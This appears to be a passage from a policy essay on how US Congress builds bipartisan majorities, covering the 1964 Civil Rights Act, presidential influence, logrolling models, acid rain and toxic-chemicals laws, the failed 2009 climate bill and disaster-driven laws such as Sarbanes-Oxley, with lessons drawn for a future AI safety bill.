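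Richard Russell of Georgia, who led the filibuster, said that cloture would never have passed without pressure from Johnson and the clergy. Russell knew the Senate well, so his opinion deserves some weight, although he had reason to blame outsiders for his defeat. Unions, church groups, farmers' organisations and American Indians were also lobbying the undecided senators. Senator Cannon of Nevada was up for re-election and reportedly under pressure from labour groups in his state.

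The most important switches were Republican. Eleven senators voted for the first time to end a civil rights filibuster, and seven of them had long records of opposing such motions. Six of the seven were Republicans, including Hickenlooper and Mundt. Without those six, cloture would have had 65 votes and failed. All six had seen the substitute bill and had been able to vote on Hickenlooper's amendments. Hickenlooper and Norris Cotton of New Hampshire voted for cloture and then against the bill itself, so neither had been converted to the policy. Dirksen had supported civil rights before he accepted this bill, and Humphrey won him over by changing the text.

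Most Republican senators also went against Barry Goldwater, who was about to become their party's presidential nominee. Goldwater opposed both cloture and the bill, yet three senators who supported his candidacy, Roman Hruska, Carl Curtis and Mundt, voted for cloture. Dirksen had amendments to offer them, and he told the Senate that racial integration was an idea whose time had come. That speech may have persuaded some colleagues, but it came after weeks of redrafting, so the vote doesn't show how much of the support was due to the speech and how much to the new text.

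In Gallup's polls, support for a law on equal access to public places rose from about half of Americans in June 1963 to about six in ten in early 1964. The March on Washington, the bombing of a Birmingham church that killed four girls, Kennedy's death and Johnson's address to Congress all happened in that period. The rise is consistent with transformational leadership by King and the movement, and perhaps by both presidents, but the polls don't show how much each contributed.

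Official histories of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 differ on who deserves credit for it. The House's historians complain that people overlook the House, while the Dirksen Center, which preserves Dirksen's legacy, gives him the central role. The National Archives credits Humphrey, Johnson and Dirksen together for ending the filibuster. That account seems the most accurate for the Senate stage.

### Why presidents rarely persuade

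Political scientists have long doubted how much presidents can achieve by persuasion. Richard Neustadt argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that presidents can seldom get what they want by giving orders and have to persuade, but by persuasion he mostly meant bargaining. Other politicians have their own voters and powers, so a president must convince them that what he wants is in their interest. This is close to what Burns later called transactional leadership.

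In *Pushing the Agenda*, a study of presidents and Congress from 1953 to 2004, Beckmann explains that the Constitution gives presidents little formal power over legislation. They can veto bills and recommend measures, but they can't introduce, amend or vote on a bill.

In *On Deaf Ears* (2003), George Edwards, who also worked on the study of failed bills under divided government, used hundreds of opinion polls to test whether presidents can get around Congress by winning over the public. He reviewed earlier research going back to Franklin Roosevelt's radio talks, then tested the idea on Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton, according to Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Clinton and Health Care* (2012). Both were famous communicators who easily won re-election, so if presidents can move opinion, their polls should show it, but they mostly didn't. Reagan regularly failed to build support for programmes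 he favoured, and support rose for some that he opposed, according to SGS Politics' *Presidents Don't Persuade* (2012).

George W. Bush also failed to win public support for sending 21,500 more troops to Iraq in January 2007. In a poll taken after his televised address, more than six in ten Americans backed a congressional resolution against the plan (Nyhan 2007).

Comparing polls from before and after a speech can understate its effect. The speech might have stopped support from falling further, and presidents may make their biggest speeches when they are already losing the argument. But the pattern covers many issues and several presidents, so it is hard to explain away entirely.

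Edwards reached a similar conclusion about Congress in *At the Margins* (1989). He compared presidents' support in roll-call votes and found that a reputation for legislative skill predicted little of that support after he accounted for circumstances such as how many seats the president's party held. A skilled president could still win a close vote, so Edwards described the influence of skill as marginal.

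### When the president takes sides

Presidential involvement can also drive the other party away. Frances Lee tested this in *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) and her book *Beyond Ideology* (2009), using Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. She sorted the votes by subject, separated out the issues that already divided liberals from conservatives, and compared votes on the president's agenda with other votes on similar matters. The parties were consistently further apart on the president's agenda.

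The effect showed up even on issues with no clear liberal or conservative side. In the Senate, 39% of these ended in party-line votes when the president took no position and 56% when he did, according to Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010). Lee again attributes this to electoral competition, since a president's success helps his party whatever the bill contains.

Her controls do not rule out every alternative explanation, because presidents choose which fights to join and may join those that the parties were about to have anyway. Still, the gap of 17 percentage points is a reason for sponsors to doubt that a presidential speech will win over the other party.

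Beckmann replies that studies of roll calls look for influence too late. Presidents help decide which issues get onto the calendar and which alternatives come up for a vote, often without changing any pivotal member's mind. They do this by mobilising allied leaders and deterring opponents before the floor debate. When he includes these earlier stages, he finds that presidents have real and often substantial influence. Johnson's role in 1964 fits this account well, because his pressure helped get the bill out of Smith's committee.

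In *Who Leads Whom?*, Brandice Canes-Wrone also argues for presidential influence. She says presidents gain most by publicising proposals that voters already like, which makes it riskier for Congress to ignore the public. But Columbia Journalism Review's *The People Have Spoken*, which draws on her work, concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether even popular presidents can move the public and Congress.

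Both replies leave presidents with some power to get laws passed. Neither requires them to change what anyone believes.

### Trump and the First Step Act

Edwards later wrote a book that treated Donald Trump as a test of his own ideas, and titled its chapter on negotiating with Congress "No Deal". The First Step Act of 2018 is a partial exception. It shortened some federal prison sentences and let many prisoners earn earlier release by taking part in rehabilitation programmes. Trump had campaigned on law and order, so he was well placed to reassure Republicans who feared looking soft on crime.

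Sentencing reform had support in both parties well before Trump endorsed it. In 2015 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a broader sentencing bill with several Republican cosponsors. The committee approved it, but Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, never brought it to the floor. The committee approved a new version 16–5 in February 2018, over the objections of Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, but McConnell again held no vote.

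In May the House voted 360–59 for a narrower bill, supported by Trump, that dealt only with prisons. Two Republicans and 57 Democrats voted against it, many of the Democrats because it left sentences unchanged. Negotiators then added some of the sentencing changes from the Senate bill. Trump endorsed the new version on 14 November, a week after Sessions left office. McConnell was still reluctant, but on 11 December he agreed to a vote, and a week later the Senate passed the bill by 87–12. Every Democrat voted yes, as did 38 of the 50 Republicans who voted. The House agreed by 358–36, with 182 Republicans in favour.

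The endorsement probably mattered most to McConnell. Grassley had the backing of his committee but couldn't make the majority leader schedule a vote, and a request from a Republican president was hard to refuse indefinitely. The endorsement also gave cautious Republicans some protection against attacks from the right. It is much less clear how many votes it changed, because the bill's text also changed that autumn, a large police union endorsed the bill, and some Republicans had supported similar bills for years.

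Democrats backed the bill even though Lee's research suggests that Trump's support should have put them off, perhaps because they had wanted shorter prison sentences for years and had helped write the bill. Lee's figures describe an average, and a minority party can accept a president's success if it gets enough of what it wants.

A president's support for a bill also seems to sway his own party more than his opposition does, given how many Republican senators voted for the infrastructure bill even though Trump opposed it. But he was out of office by then, so he could neither veto the bill nor offer senators anything in return for voting against it.

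### Chairs and minority leaders

The leaders who mattered most in 1964 and 2018 could either get a bill to a vote or assure wary colleagues that its terms were acceptable. Celler and Grassley kept their bills alive as committee chairs, while Smith and McConnell showed how long one person could delay a bill. McCulloch had no power to schedule anything, but House Republicans trusted him, and his conditions shaped the strategy for both chambers. Dirksen did the same in the Senate, where he could negotiate changes in return for Republican votes.

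King and the Birmingham marchers come closest to Burns's idea of transforming leaders, because they changed what Kennedy asked for and probably what many voters would support. But they held no office, and the law still needed people in Congress to settle its terms.

For frontier AI, Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, could play something like McCulloch's part. He and Lori Trahan would first have to settle their dispute over state laws, just as McCulloch needed terms he could accept before he delivered his votes. In the Senate, Dirksen's role would fall to the Republican leader or to any Republican who could bring along at least three colleagues. Dirksen worked with a Democratic president eager to share the credit, whereas a Republican senator in 2027 would also have to win over, or defy, a president of the same party who has resisted new AI rules.

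## How does bargaining build a majority from both parties?

Everett Dirksen could win votes for the 1964 civil rights bill without changing anyone's views, because he could offer amendments. Most bipartisan laws pass in roughly this way. Sponsors need concessions they can make while keeping the law's main duties intact, and they need to bargain with people who can deliver votes. A 2009 climate bill failed even though its backers had plenty to concede, because they had bargained with people who couldn't deliver enough votes.

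### What sponsors can offer

The simplest offer is to drop part of the bill, which is also the most common offer by Curry and Lee's count. Sponsors of an AI safety bill might keep audits and incident reports but drop the government's power to suspend a model.

Compensation leaves the duties in place but gives something to the people who bear the cost, such as money, free permits or extra time to comply. Members can also trade votes across issues, which political scientists call logrolling. Since 1973, farm bills have usually combined crop subsidies, which rural members want, with food stamps, which matter more to members from cities. Because both programs are in one bill, neither group can secure its own and then vote against the other's.

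The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold explained in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that voters can punish a member for a cost only if they notice it, connect it to something the government did, and know that the member helped to do it. Sponsors can prevent any of these three things by delaying the costs until after the next election, leaving the painful decisions to an agency, or passing the bill without a roll call, as the Senate did with the toxic chemicals law of 2016.

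Leaders who want a law with broad national benefits often add local projects, such as a bridge or a bypass, for members whose votes they need. In her data on highway bills, Diana Evans found that members who received projects were more likely to side with the committee leaders who had granted them (*Greasing the Wheels*, 2004). Congress banned these projects, known as earmarks, in 2011 but brought them back in 2021.

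### How many votes to buy

William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that a coalition should be just big enough to win. If the winners are dividing a fixed prize, each extra member takes a share without helping the coalition win, so a sponsor who needs 60 senators should stop at 60.

Stopping at a bare majority is risky if an opponent can still respond. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two rival vote buyers who move in turn, with the losing side given a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. It shows that a larger coalition can then cost less than a bare majority.

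Suppose a chamber has nine legislators and a bill needs five votes. Six have no opinion on the bill. The other three dislike it and would need 10, 30 and 50 units of compensation to become neutral. Anyone who gets no offer votes no. After the sponsor makes its offers, the opponent will try to buy votes back only if it can defeat the bill for less than 60 units.

If the sponsor signs up exactly five members, the opponent has to win back only one. The sponsor must therefore pay each of the five 60, or the opponent will outbid it for the cheapest, and the total is 300. With six members the opponent has to win back two, so 30 each is enough. In general, a coalition of m members costs:

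60m ÷ (m − 4) + compensation for members who dislike the bill

| Coalition | Votes the opponent must win back | Payment per member | Extra compensation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 300 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 180 |
| 7 | 3 | 20 | 10 | 150 |
| 8 | 4 | 15 | 40 | 160 |
| 9 | 5 | 12 | 90 | 198 |

Seven members cost half as much as five. An eighth would add more in compensation than the sponsor saves on everyone else.

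In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (2000), Banks showed that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for a bare majority was wrong. They replied that his result further supported their general claim that bare majorities should be rare.

Real sponsors mostly win votes with amendments and projects, and they don't know how much an opponent will offer. Members also join bills that are going to pass anyway, so a lopsided vote doesn't prove that anyone bargained for the extra votes. Still, the model suggests that Democrats should seek more than four Republican votes in the Senate in 2027. With exactly four, opponents of an AI safety bill could block cloture by winning back one senator, but with eight they would have to win back five.

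### Acid rain in 1990

In the 1980s, sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants, many of them in the Midwest, was falling as acid rain on the Northeast and Canada. Members of Congress from the Northeast and West introduced many bills to reduce these emissions, but none passed. Joskow and Schmalensee's *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* attributes this mainly to three people. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, feared that any clean air bill would tighten standards for cars. Robert Byrd, the Senate's Democratic leader, came from West Virginia, which mined and burned high-sulphur coal. President Ronald Reagan opposed environmental regulation in general.

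By 1989, George H. W. Bush had succeeded Reagan after promising to be "the Environmental President". George Mitchell of Maine, a strong supporter of acid rain controls, had replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader. Members of Congress still disagreed over who should pay. Most of the cost would fall on a few Midwestern states. Some earlier bills would have spread it through a national electricity tax, but Western and Northeastern states did not want to pay for the Midwest's clean-up.

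Bush's bill drew on a plan for tradable pollution allowances from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. The law would limit power plants' total sulphur dioxide emissions to about half their 1980 level and give utilities allowances, each good for one ton. Suppose one plant can cut a ton for $100 and another would have to spend $400. If the first plant makes the cut and sells its spare allowance to the second for $250, both are $150 better off and total emissions are the same.

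Congress gave nearly all the allowances away free. In the first phase, from 1995 to 1999, the 263 dirtiest generating units received roughly this much:

allowances (tons a year) = past fuel use × 2.5 ÷ 2,000

The first-phase formula measured fuel use in millions of British thermal units, a unit of heat, and allowed 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide for each million. The second phase began in 2000 and covered almost every fossil-fuel plant. Its basic formula allowed 1.2 pounds per million, or the plant's own 1985 rate if that was lower.

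Lawmakers expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year, so they had a lot to bargain with. About 30 provisions governed the second phase, and many of them helped particular states or companies. One favoured plants that burned lignite, a low-grade coal, in North Dakota, whose senator Quentin Burdick chaired the Senate environment committee. Republican leaders insisted on another for Florida so that Senator Connie Mack could claim credit for it. States with clean power plants could draw on a pool of 125,000 allowances a year, and ten Midwestern states shared 50,000.

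Ohio, Indiana and Illinois also received a bonus of 200,000 allowances a year in the first phase. Another 3.5 million went to utilities that installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases and so let plants keep burning high-sulphur coal. Negotiators obtained those allowances by starting the first phase a year earlier than Bush had proposed.

Most of these favours did little to weaken the law, because of a clause that negotiators called the ratchet. It required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to add up nearly all the claims and then scale everyone's share down to a fixed total. An extra allowance for one utility therefore came mostly from other utilities.

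Byrd wanted cash for miners who would lose their jobs. His $500 million plan lost 50–49 after the White House threatened a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Obstacle to Clean Air Bill Passage* (1990). Joe Biden, then a senator, had supported the plan but voted against it after Bush's chief of staff phoned to say that it guaranteed a veto. Two Republicans from states without high-sulphur coal miners voted for the plan, and Joskow and Schmalensee suspect that they wanted to provoke the veto and kill the whole bill. The House later voted 274–146 for a smaller programme, costing up to $250 million over five years, for any worker who lost a job because of the law (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

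The Senate passed the bill 89–11. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55* shows that 39 of 45 Republicans and 50 of 55 Democrats voted for it. The five Democrats who voted against it all came from West Virginia, Illinois and Ohio. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that the House passed its version 401–21, with support from 87% of Republicans and 96% of Democrats. According to the EPA, both chambers approved the final text overwhelmingly.

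It is harder to show that the allowances won those votes, because neither chamber held a recorded vote on how to divide them. Joskow and Schmalensee therefore simulated votes, assuming members would choose whichever formula gave their state more allowances. In these simulations, the actual allocation beat the plausible alternatives. Schmalensee had helped negotiate the deal for the Bush administration, so he was partly assessing his own work.

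The biggest losers got little compensation. In the second phase, West Virginia received about 94,000 fewer allowances a year than the average under three alternative formulas, and Pennsylvania 88,000 fewer. California and New York each received roughly 60,000 more. Negotiators added the bonus for Ohio, Indiana and Illinois late in the talks between the two chambers, so it can't explain the Senate's 89–11 vote either. The change of president and majority leader probably did more to end the deadlock, while the allowances helped keep a very large coalition together.

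### Toxic chemicals in 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left tens of thousands of chemicals on the market without testing. The EPA needed evidence that a chemical might be harmful before it could demand the tests that would provide such evidence. In 2013 Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, agreed on a bill to replace that system. Lautenberg died soon afterwards. Congress passed the law, which is named after him, in 2016, and President Barack Obama signed it on 22 June. TURI's *TSCA Preemption Provisions* describes it as the first update since 1976. The law lets the EPA order companies to test chemicals and requires it to review those already in use and to rule on new ones before they go on sale.

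Chemical companies accepted these powers largely because states had begun to act on their own. More than 30 had restricted individual chemicals, including mercury, formaldehyde and some flame retardants, according to the law firm K&L Gates. Manufacturers wanted limits on what states could do in return for accepting stronger federal regulation. Some members of Congress now propose the same exchange for AI.

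The Lautenberg Act restricts the states one chemical at a time. Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* Act and the Environmental Defense Fund (2016) describe the sequence:

1. The EPA names a chemical as a high priority and publishes the uses and risks that it will study. States must then stop adding restrictions within that scope, which both sides called the "pause".
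2. If the EPA finds those uses safe, the bar on state restrictions becomes permanent.
3. If it finds an unreasonable risk, the pause ends and states can act until the EPA issues its own final rule. That rule then overrides most state restrictions on the same uses, although a state can keep one that is identical to the federal requirement.

States kept any restriction they adopted before 22 April 2016. They can also keep taking new action under laws in force on 31 August 2003. That date protected a Massachusetts law on toxics and California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016) calls these two exemptions critical to the compromise. State laws that only require companies to disclose information also survived.

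A state can ask the EPA for a waiver from the pause, and gets it automatically if the agency doesn't answer within 180 days. The pause also doesn't apply to reviews that manufacturers request, so a company can't stop a state from acting simply by asking for a federal review. In *2016 Amendments to TSCA*, the industry's trade association, the American Chemistry Council, nevertheless lists the right to request reviews among the manufacturers' priorities that the law protects.

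The votes suggest that these changes mattered. The Senate environment committee approved an earlier version 15–5 in April 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service, and all five opponents were Democrats or independents who sat with them. One was Barbara Boxer of California, the committee's senior Democrat. She supported the bill by the time she gave a speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2016), listing what the states had gained since the committee vote. The gains included easier waivers and an exemption from the pause for the first ten chemicals the EPA reviews. By then, only 12 House members had voted against the bill.

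The remaining opponents had too few allies to stop the bill. Several state attorneys general had argued during the negotiations that a pause could leave the public without protection for years while the EPA reached a decision. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, thought the final law was too weak. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, delayed the Senate vote for nearly two weeks, saying that he needed time to read the bill.

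### The climate bill of 2009

The American Clean Energy and Security Act applied the acid rain method to carbon dioxide across most of the economy. It was usually called Waxman–Markey, after its sponsors, the Democratic representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. Its main backer was the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), an alliance of environmental groups and large companies. Bartosiewicz and Miley, two journalists who studied the campaign, say USCAP formed in 2007 and had 32 members by the end of 2008. According to Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013), USCAP published a detailed plan in January 2009 that its members had already negotiated among themselves.

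Waxman and Markey then made many more concessions. They gave away about 85% of the early allowances, many of them to local electricity companies on condition that customers got the benefit. Collin Peterson, the Democrat who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, won farmers the chance to earn carbon credits under the supervision of the Agriculture Department, which they trusted more than the EPA. The House passed the bill 219–212 in June 2009. Schmalensee and Stavins report that 83% of Democrats voted for it but only 4% of Republicans. In July 2010 Senate leaders gave up on a companion bill without a vote.

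The bargain's main weakness was that USCAP had expected its corporate members to deliver Republican votes, according to *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), Harvard Magazine's report on Skocpol's work. Companies could promise not to fight the bill, but Republican senators also had to worry about conservative voters. During the summer recess of 2009, activists from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, filled town hall meetings and attacked the bill as "cap-and-tax". Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* says that the bill's supporters did very little to answer them. The bill had passed the House with only a few votes to spare, and its opponents had a year to pressure senators.

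The sponsors had not secured their own party's votes either. Democrats held 60 Senate seats for part of that period, but in Physics Today's *Divisions heat up as Senate mulls carbon caps*, one lobbyist counted more than half of them as undecided and expected only a handful of Republicans to vote for limits on carbon.

Skocpol thinks supporters should have spent less time making deals in Washington and more time organising voters. She favours a plan to return the money from permit sales to households, so that ordinary people would have a reason to defend it. The economist Matthew Kahn is more pessimistic in Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013). In research with colleagues, he found that conservative representatives from poor districts with high carbon emissions voted against carbon limits, and it isn't obvious that a bigger campaign would have changed that.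 Unemployment was also high, and Kahn found that people in states where it was rising searched less for "global warming".

The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) blames the attempt to conceal the cost. The group campaigns for an openly declared tax, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument does point to a danger in the tactics Arnold described. When sponsors avoid talking about a cost, opponents can describe it to voters first.

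Grist writer David Roberts, quoted by In These Times' *Giant Green Steps*, blames the Senate's supermajority requirement for the failure of the climate bill that USCAP backed. The requirement did make passage harder, but the Clean Air Act amendments faced it too and won 89 votes. Mitchell had opened the 1990 negotiations to every senator, and a Republican president's staff attended. USCAP, by contrast, settled much of its deal with companies before most senators had asked for anything.

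### Do bargained laws last?

Bargaining can weaken a law, as critics of bargaining say, but the compromise on the 1990 clean air bill did not remove everything that industry disliked. To satisfy the Bush administration, Senate negotiators weakened the rules for cars and fuels, and an attempt to restore a second round of cuts in car emissions failed, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The League of Conservation Voters complained in its *LCV Scorecard 1990* (1990) that the bill "got chewed up in compromise". The oil industry also attacked the final text, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Clean Air Amendments Draw Industry Fire* (1990).

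The acid rain programme worked well. Schmalensee and Stavins report that power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004 and 5.1 million in 2010. They put the annual benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion, mostly from better human health, and the annual costs at no more than $2 billion. Cheaper rail transport of low-sulphur coal, rather than the law, accounted for about a third of the early reductions.

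Later Congresses may also undo a bargained law. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major reforms after they passed. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 passed with votes from both parties and removed many tax breaks, but later Congresses added many new ones. Airline deregulation lasted much better, because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it and Congress closed the agency that had set fares. Patashnik concludes that a reform survives if it changes who has a stake in the policy, for example by leading companies to make investments they would lose if Congress reversed it.

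Broad coalitions may make laws last, as defenders of compromise argue, because a party that helped write a law has less reason to repeal it. But a broad vote alone is not enough. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare's coverage of very large medical bills by 328–72 in the House and 86–11 in the Senate. The law charged better-off older people extra to pay for the expansion. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

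The acid rain programme had a broad coalition behind it, and companies had invested heavily in it. Congress never repealed it, but the market in allowances collapsed anyway. The 1990 law fixed the limit on emissions and gave the EPA no power to tighten it when scientists found that sulphur pollution was much more harmful to health than they had thought. In 2005 George W. Bush's administration tried to tighten the limit through a regulation under another part of the Clean Air Act. A federal court struck down the regulation in July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. By 2012 it was 56 cents, because stricter state-by-state limits had left utilities with little use for allowances.

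Leaving more to the agency avoids that problem but makes the rules easier for a later president to undo. The Biden administration tightened limits on toxic emissions from power plants in 2024, and the Trump administration cancelled the change. In June 2026 the Senate voted 46–53 against taking up a measure to restore the stricter limits (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Rejects Effort to Restore Biden Power Plant Emission Rule*, 2026). Sponsors of an AI safety law would have to choose which duties to write into the statute, where they would be hard to update, and which to leave to an agency under a president who may not want to enforce them.

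## Do disasters lead to safety laws?

After a disaster, Congress can pass a major law in months, sometimes with no votes against it, whereas sponsors of the acid rain and toxic chemicals laws bargained for years. But the disasters that led to laws mostly strengthened or sped up existing proposals, and other disasters led to no comparable law.

Scholars of regulation often say that new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, a view that *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls a commonplace. In the usual account, an event shows what can go wrong in an unregulated market, the public is outraged, and politicians respond. If that is right, a large enough shock moves both parties at once. Sarah Binder's data offer some support, because they show that Congress acted on every salient issue that arose from the September 11 attacks.

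### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave disasters a smaller role. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington, he described three "streams" that develop largely independently of each other. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem that government should fix. In the second, specialists in agencies, universities and congressional offices work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, including election results, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

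A major change becomes likely when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and leaders willing to act on it come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster, a change of president or the expiry of an existing law can open one, but a disaster supplies only the problem. Windows usually close quickly, because attention moves elsewhere, sympathetic officials leave, or people decide the problem has been dealt with. Much therefore depends on what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, who keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem comes along.

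In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony to Congress. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Because he started with the events rather than the laws, he could also see cases in which little happened afterward.

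The results of past disasters varied widely. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes did as much damage or more, but no comparable group formed around them, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed a law the next year. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, supporters and opponents of nuclear power disagreed about what the accident proved.

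### The elixir deaths of 1937

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but did not require companies to test a drug before selling it. In June 1933 Royal Copeland, a Democratic senator from New York and a physician, introduced a bill to replace the act. The Senate passed versions of it in 1935 and 1937, and the House passed one in 1936. The 1936 attempt failed over which agency should regulate false advertising. Copeland offered a compromise that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over advertisements affecting health, but the House rejected it 190–70, preferring to leave all false advertising to the Federal Trade Commission.

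In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children, though counts differ. The FDA recovered almost all of the 240 gallons on the market. It had the legal power to do so only because the label called the product an "elixir", which means a solution containing alcohol, and the product contained none.

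Copeland responded with a short bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government found them safe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version, which a House committee added to Copeland's main bill. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) reports that under the final law, a company had to send the FDA its safety studies and could then sell the drug unless the agency objected within a set period. None of the earlier bills contained this rule. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, thought the deaths could well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of those bills.

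Historians disagree about whether the deaths also got the bill through Congress. FDA's *Part II*, a history on the agency's website, credits the public outcry with propelling it. But Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the original bill, writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and complains that the press hardly covered the bill at any stage. In March 1938 Congress also settled the advertising dispute in a separate law, removing the obstacle that had stopped the bill in 1936. The deaths clearly explain the testing rule, but they may only have hastened the passage of the rest of the bill.

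Bargaining continued after the deaths. Apple growers, who feared strict limits on pesticide residues, won a new way to challenge the agency's regulations in court, but negotiators from the two chambers later narrowed it. On 1 June 1938 the House voted 59–27 against sending the bill back to committee. Cavers gives no roll call on final passage. The Senate accepted the final text without debate, and Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 25 June. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in each chamber, so the law is weak evidence of whether a disaster can unite two evenly matched parties.

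### Thalidomide in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, spent three years investigating the drug industry and introduced a bill in 1961. He wanted lower prices and stricter regulation. Industry lobbying had held him back for years, according to Capital & Main.

Meanwhile, a sedative called thalidomide was causing severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. It harmed at least 10,000 children in Europe. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, resisted the manufacturer's application. On 15 July 1962 the Washington Post told her story on its front page.

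Kefauver told the press about thalidomide that July to revive a bill he thought was losing momentum, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Americans then learned that the manufacturer had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for trials. About 20,000 patients received them, and 17 women later reported having babies with deformities. Lehnhard gives a figure of nine, from a 1962 FDA survey.

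The final law tightened control of drug trials and generally required patients' informed consent. It also ended the rule that let a new drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. This requirement was one of the most important changes in the law, but it had little to do with thalidomide. The problem with thalidomide was safety, and the 1938 law had already given Kelsey the power to keep it off the market. Kefauver and the FDA had wanted proof of effectiveness before the scandal, which gave them the votes to require it.

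The Senate passed the drug safety bill 78–0 on 23 August 1962. A New York Times report, *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, called the result a victory for Kefauver, but the Senate had rejected his plan to bring down prices. The House approved the final text 347–0 on 4 October, as Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress* records, and John F. Kennedy signed it six days later. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to national shock and gave Kefauver's investigation little credit. That seems fair as an account of the votes, but without the investigation there might have been no bill ready when the shock came.

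### Enron and WorldCom

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is better evidence that a shock can lead both parties to act. Republicans held the House and the White House, while Democrats controlled the Senate by a single seat. Enron, an energy company that had used complicated accounting to hide debts, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Thousands of employees lost their jobs, and many lost retirement savings invested in the company's shares.

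Congress had no comprehensive accounting bill pending at the time, but the main ideas were familiar. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, had tried to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Accounting firms and their allies in Congress objected, and he settled for a weaker rule.

On 24 April 2002 the House voted 334–90 to pass a bill by Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican. Many Democrats thought it too weak. Paul Sarbanes, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wrote a stricter one, with a new board to inspect auditors and with tighter limits on their consulting work. His committee approved it 17–4 on 18 June, but it was very uncertain whether the House or George W. Bush would accept it.

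A week later WorldCom, a telecommunications company, admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion in expenses. Opposition to Sarbanes's bill collapsed, and the Senate passed it 97–0 on 15 July after adding criminal penalties. The final law, which mostly followed the Senate's version, passed the House 423–3 and the Senate 99–0 on 25 July. Bush, who had preferred milder measures, signed it on 30 July.

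Enron alone had led to a House bill that most of the accounting industry could accept. The WorldCom scandal came when Sarbanes's stronger bill had just cleared committee and midterm elections were four months away. It is hard to know whether WorldCom would have had the same effect a year earlier, before Sarbanes had a bill.

Laws passed quickly can also be poor ones. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that Congress had included several rules on company management in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that the research of the time did not support. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller public companies from one of the act's most expensive requirements, an outside auditor's report on their internal controls, but the board that inspects auditors remained in place.

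### Equifax in 2017

On 7 September 2017 Equifax, one of the three main American credit-reporting companies, announced that hackers had stolen personal data, including Social Security numbers and dates of birth. The theft affected about 147 million people, by the final count. Equifax had failed to fix a known flaw in its software. Members of both parties sharply criticized its former chief executive at hearings that October.

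Congress had considered proposals for national data security rules since at least 2005, but it still passed none. In October 2017 the Senate even voted 51–50, with Vice President Mike Pence breaking the tie, to cancel a new rule that would have made it easier for customers to sue financial companies as a group. The following May, Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit records, as part of a law that mainly loosened rules for banks.

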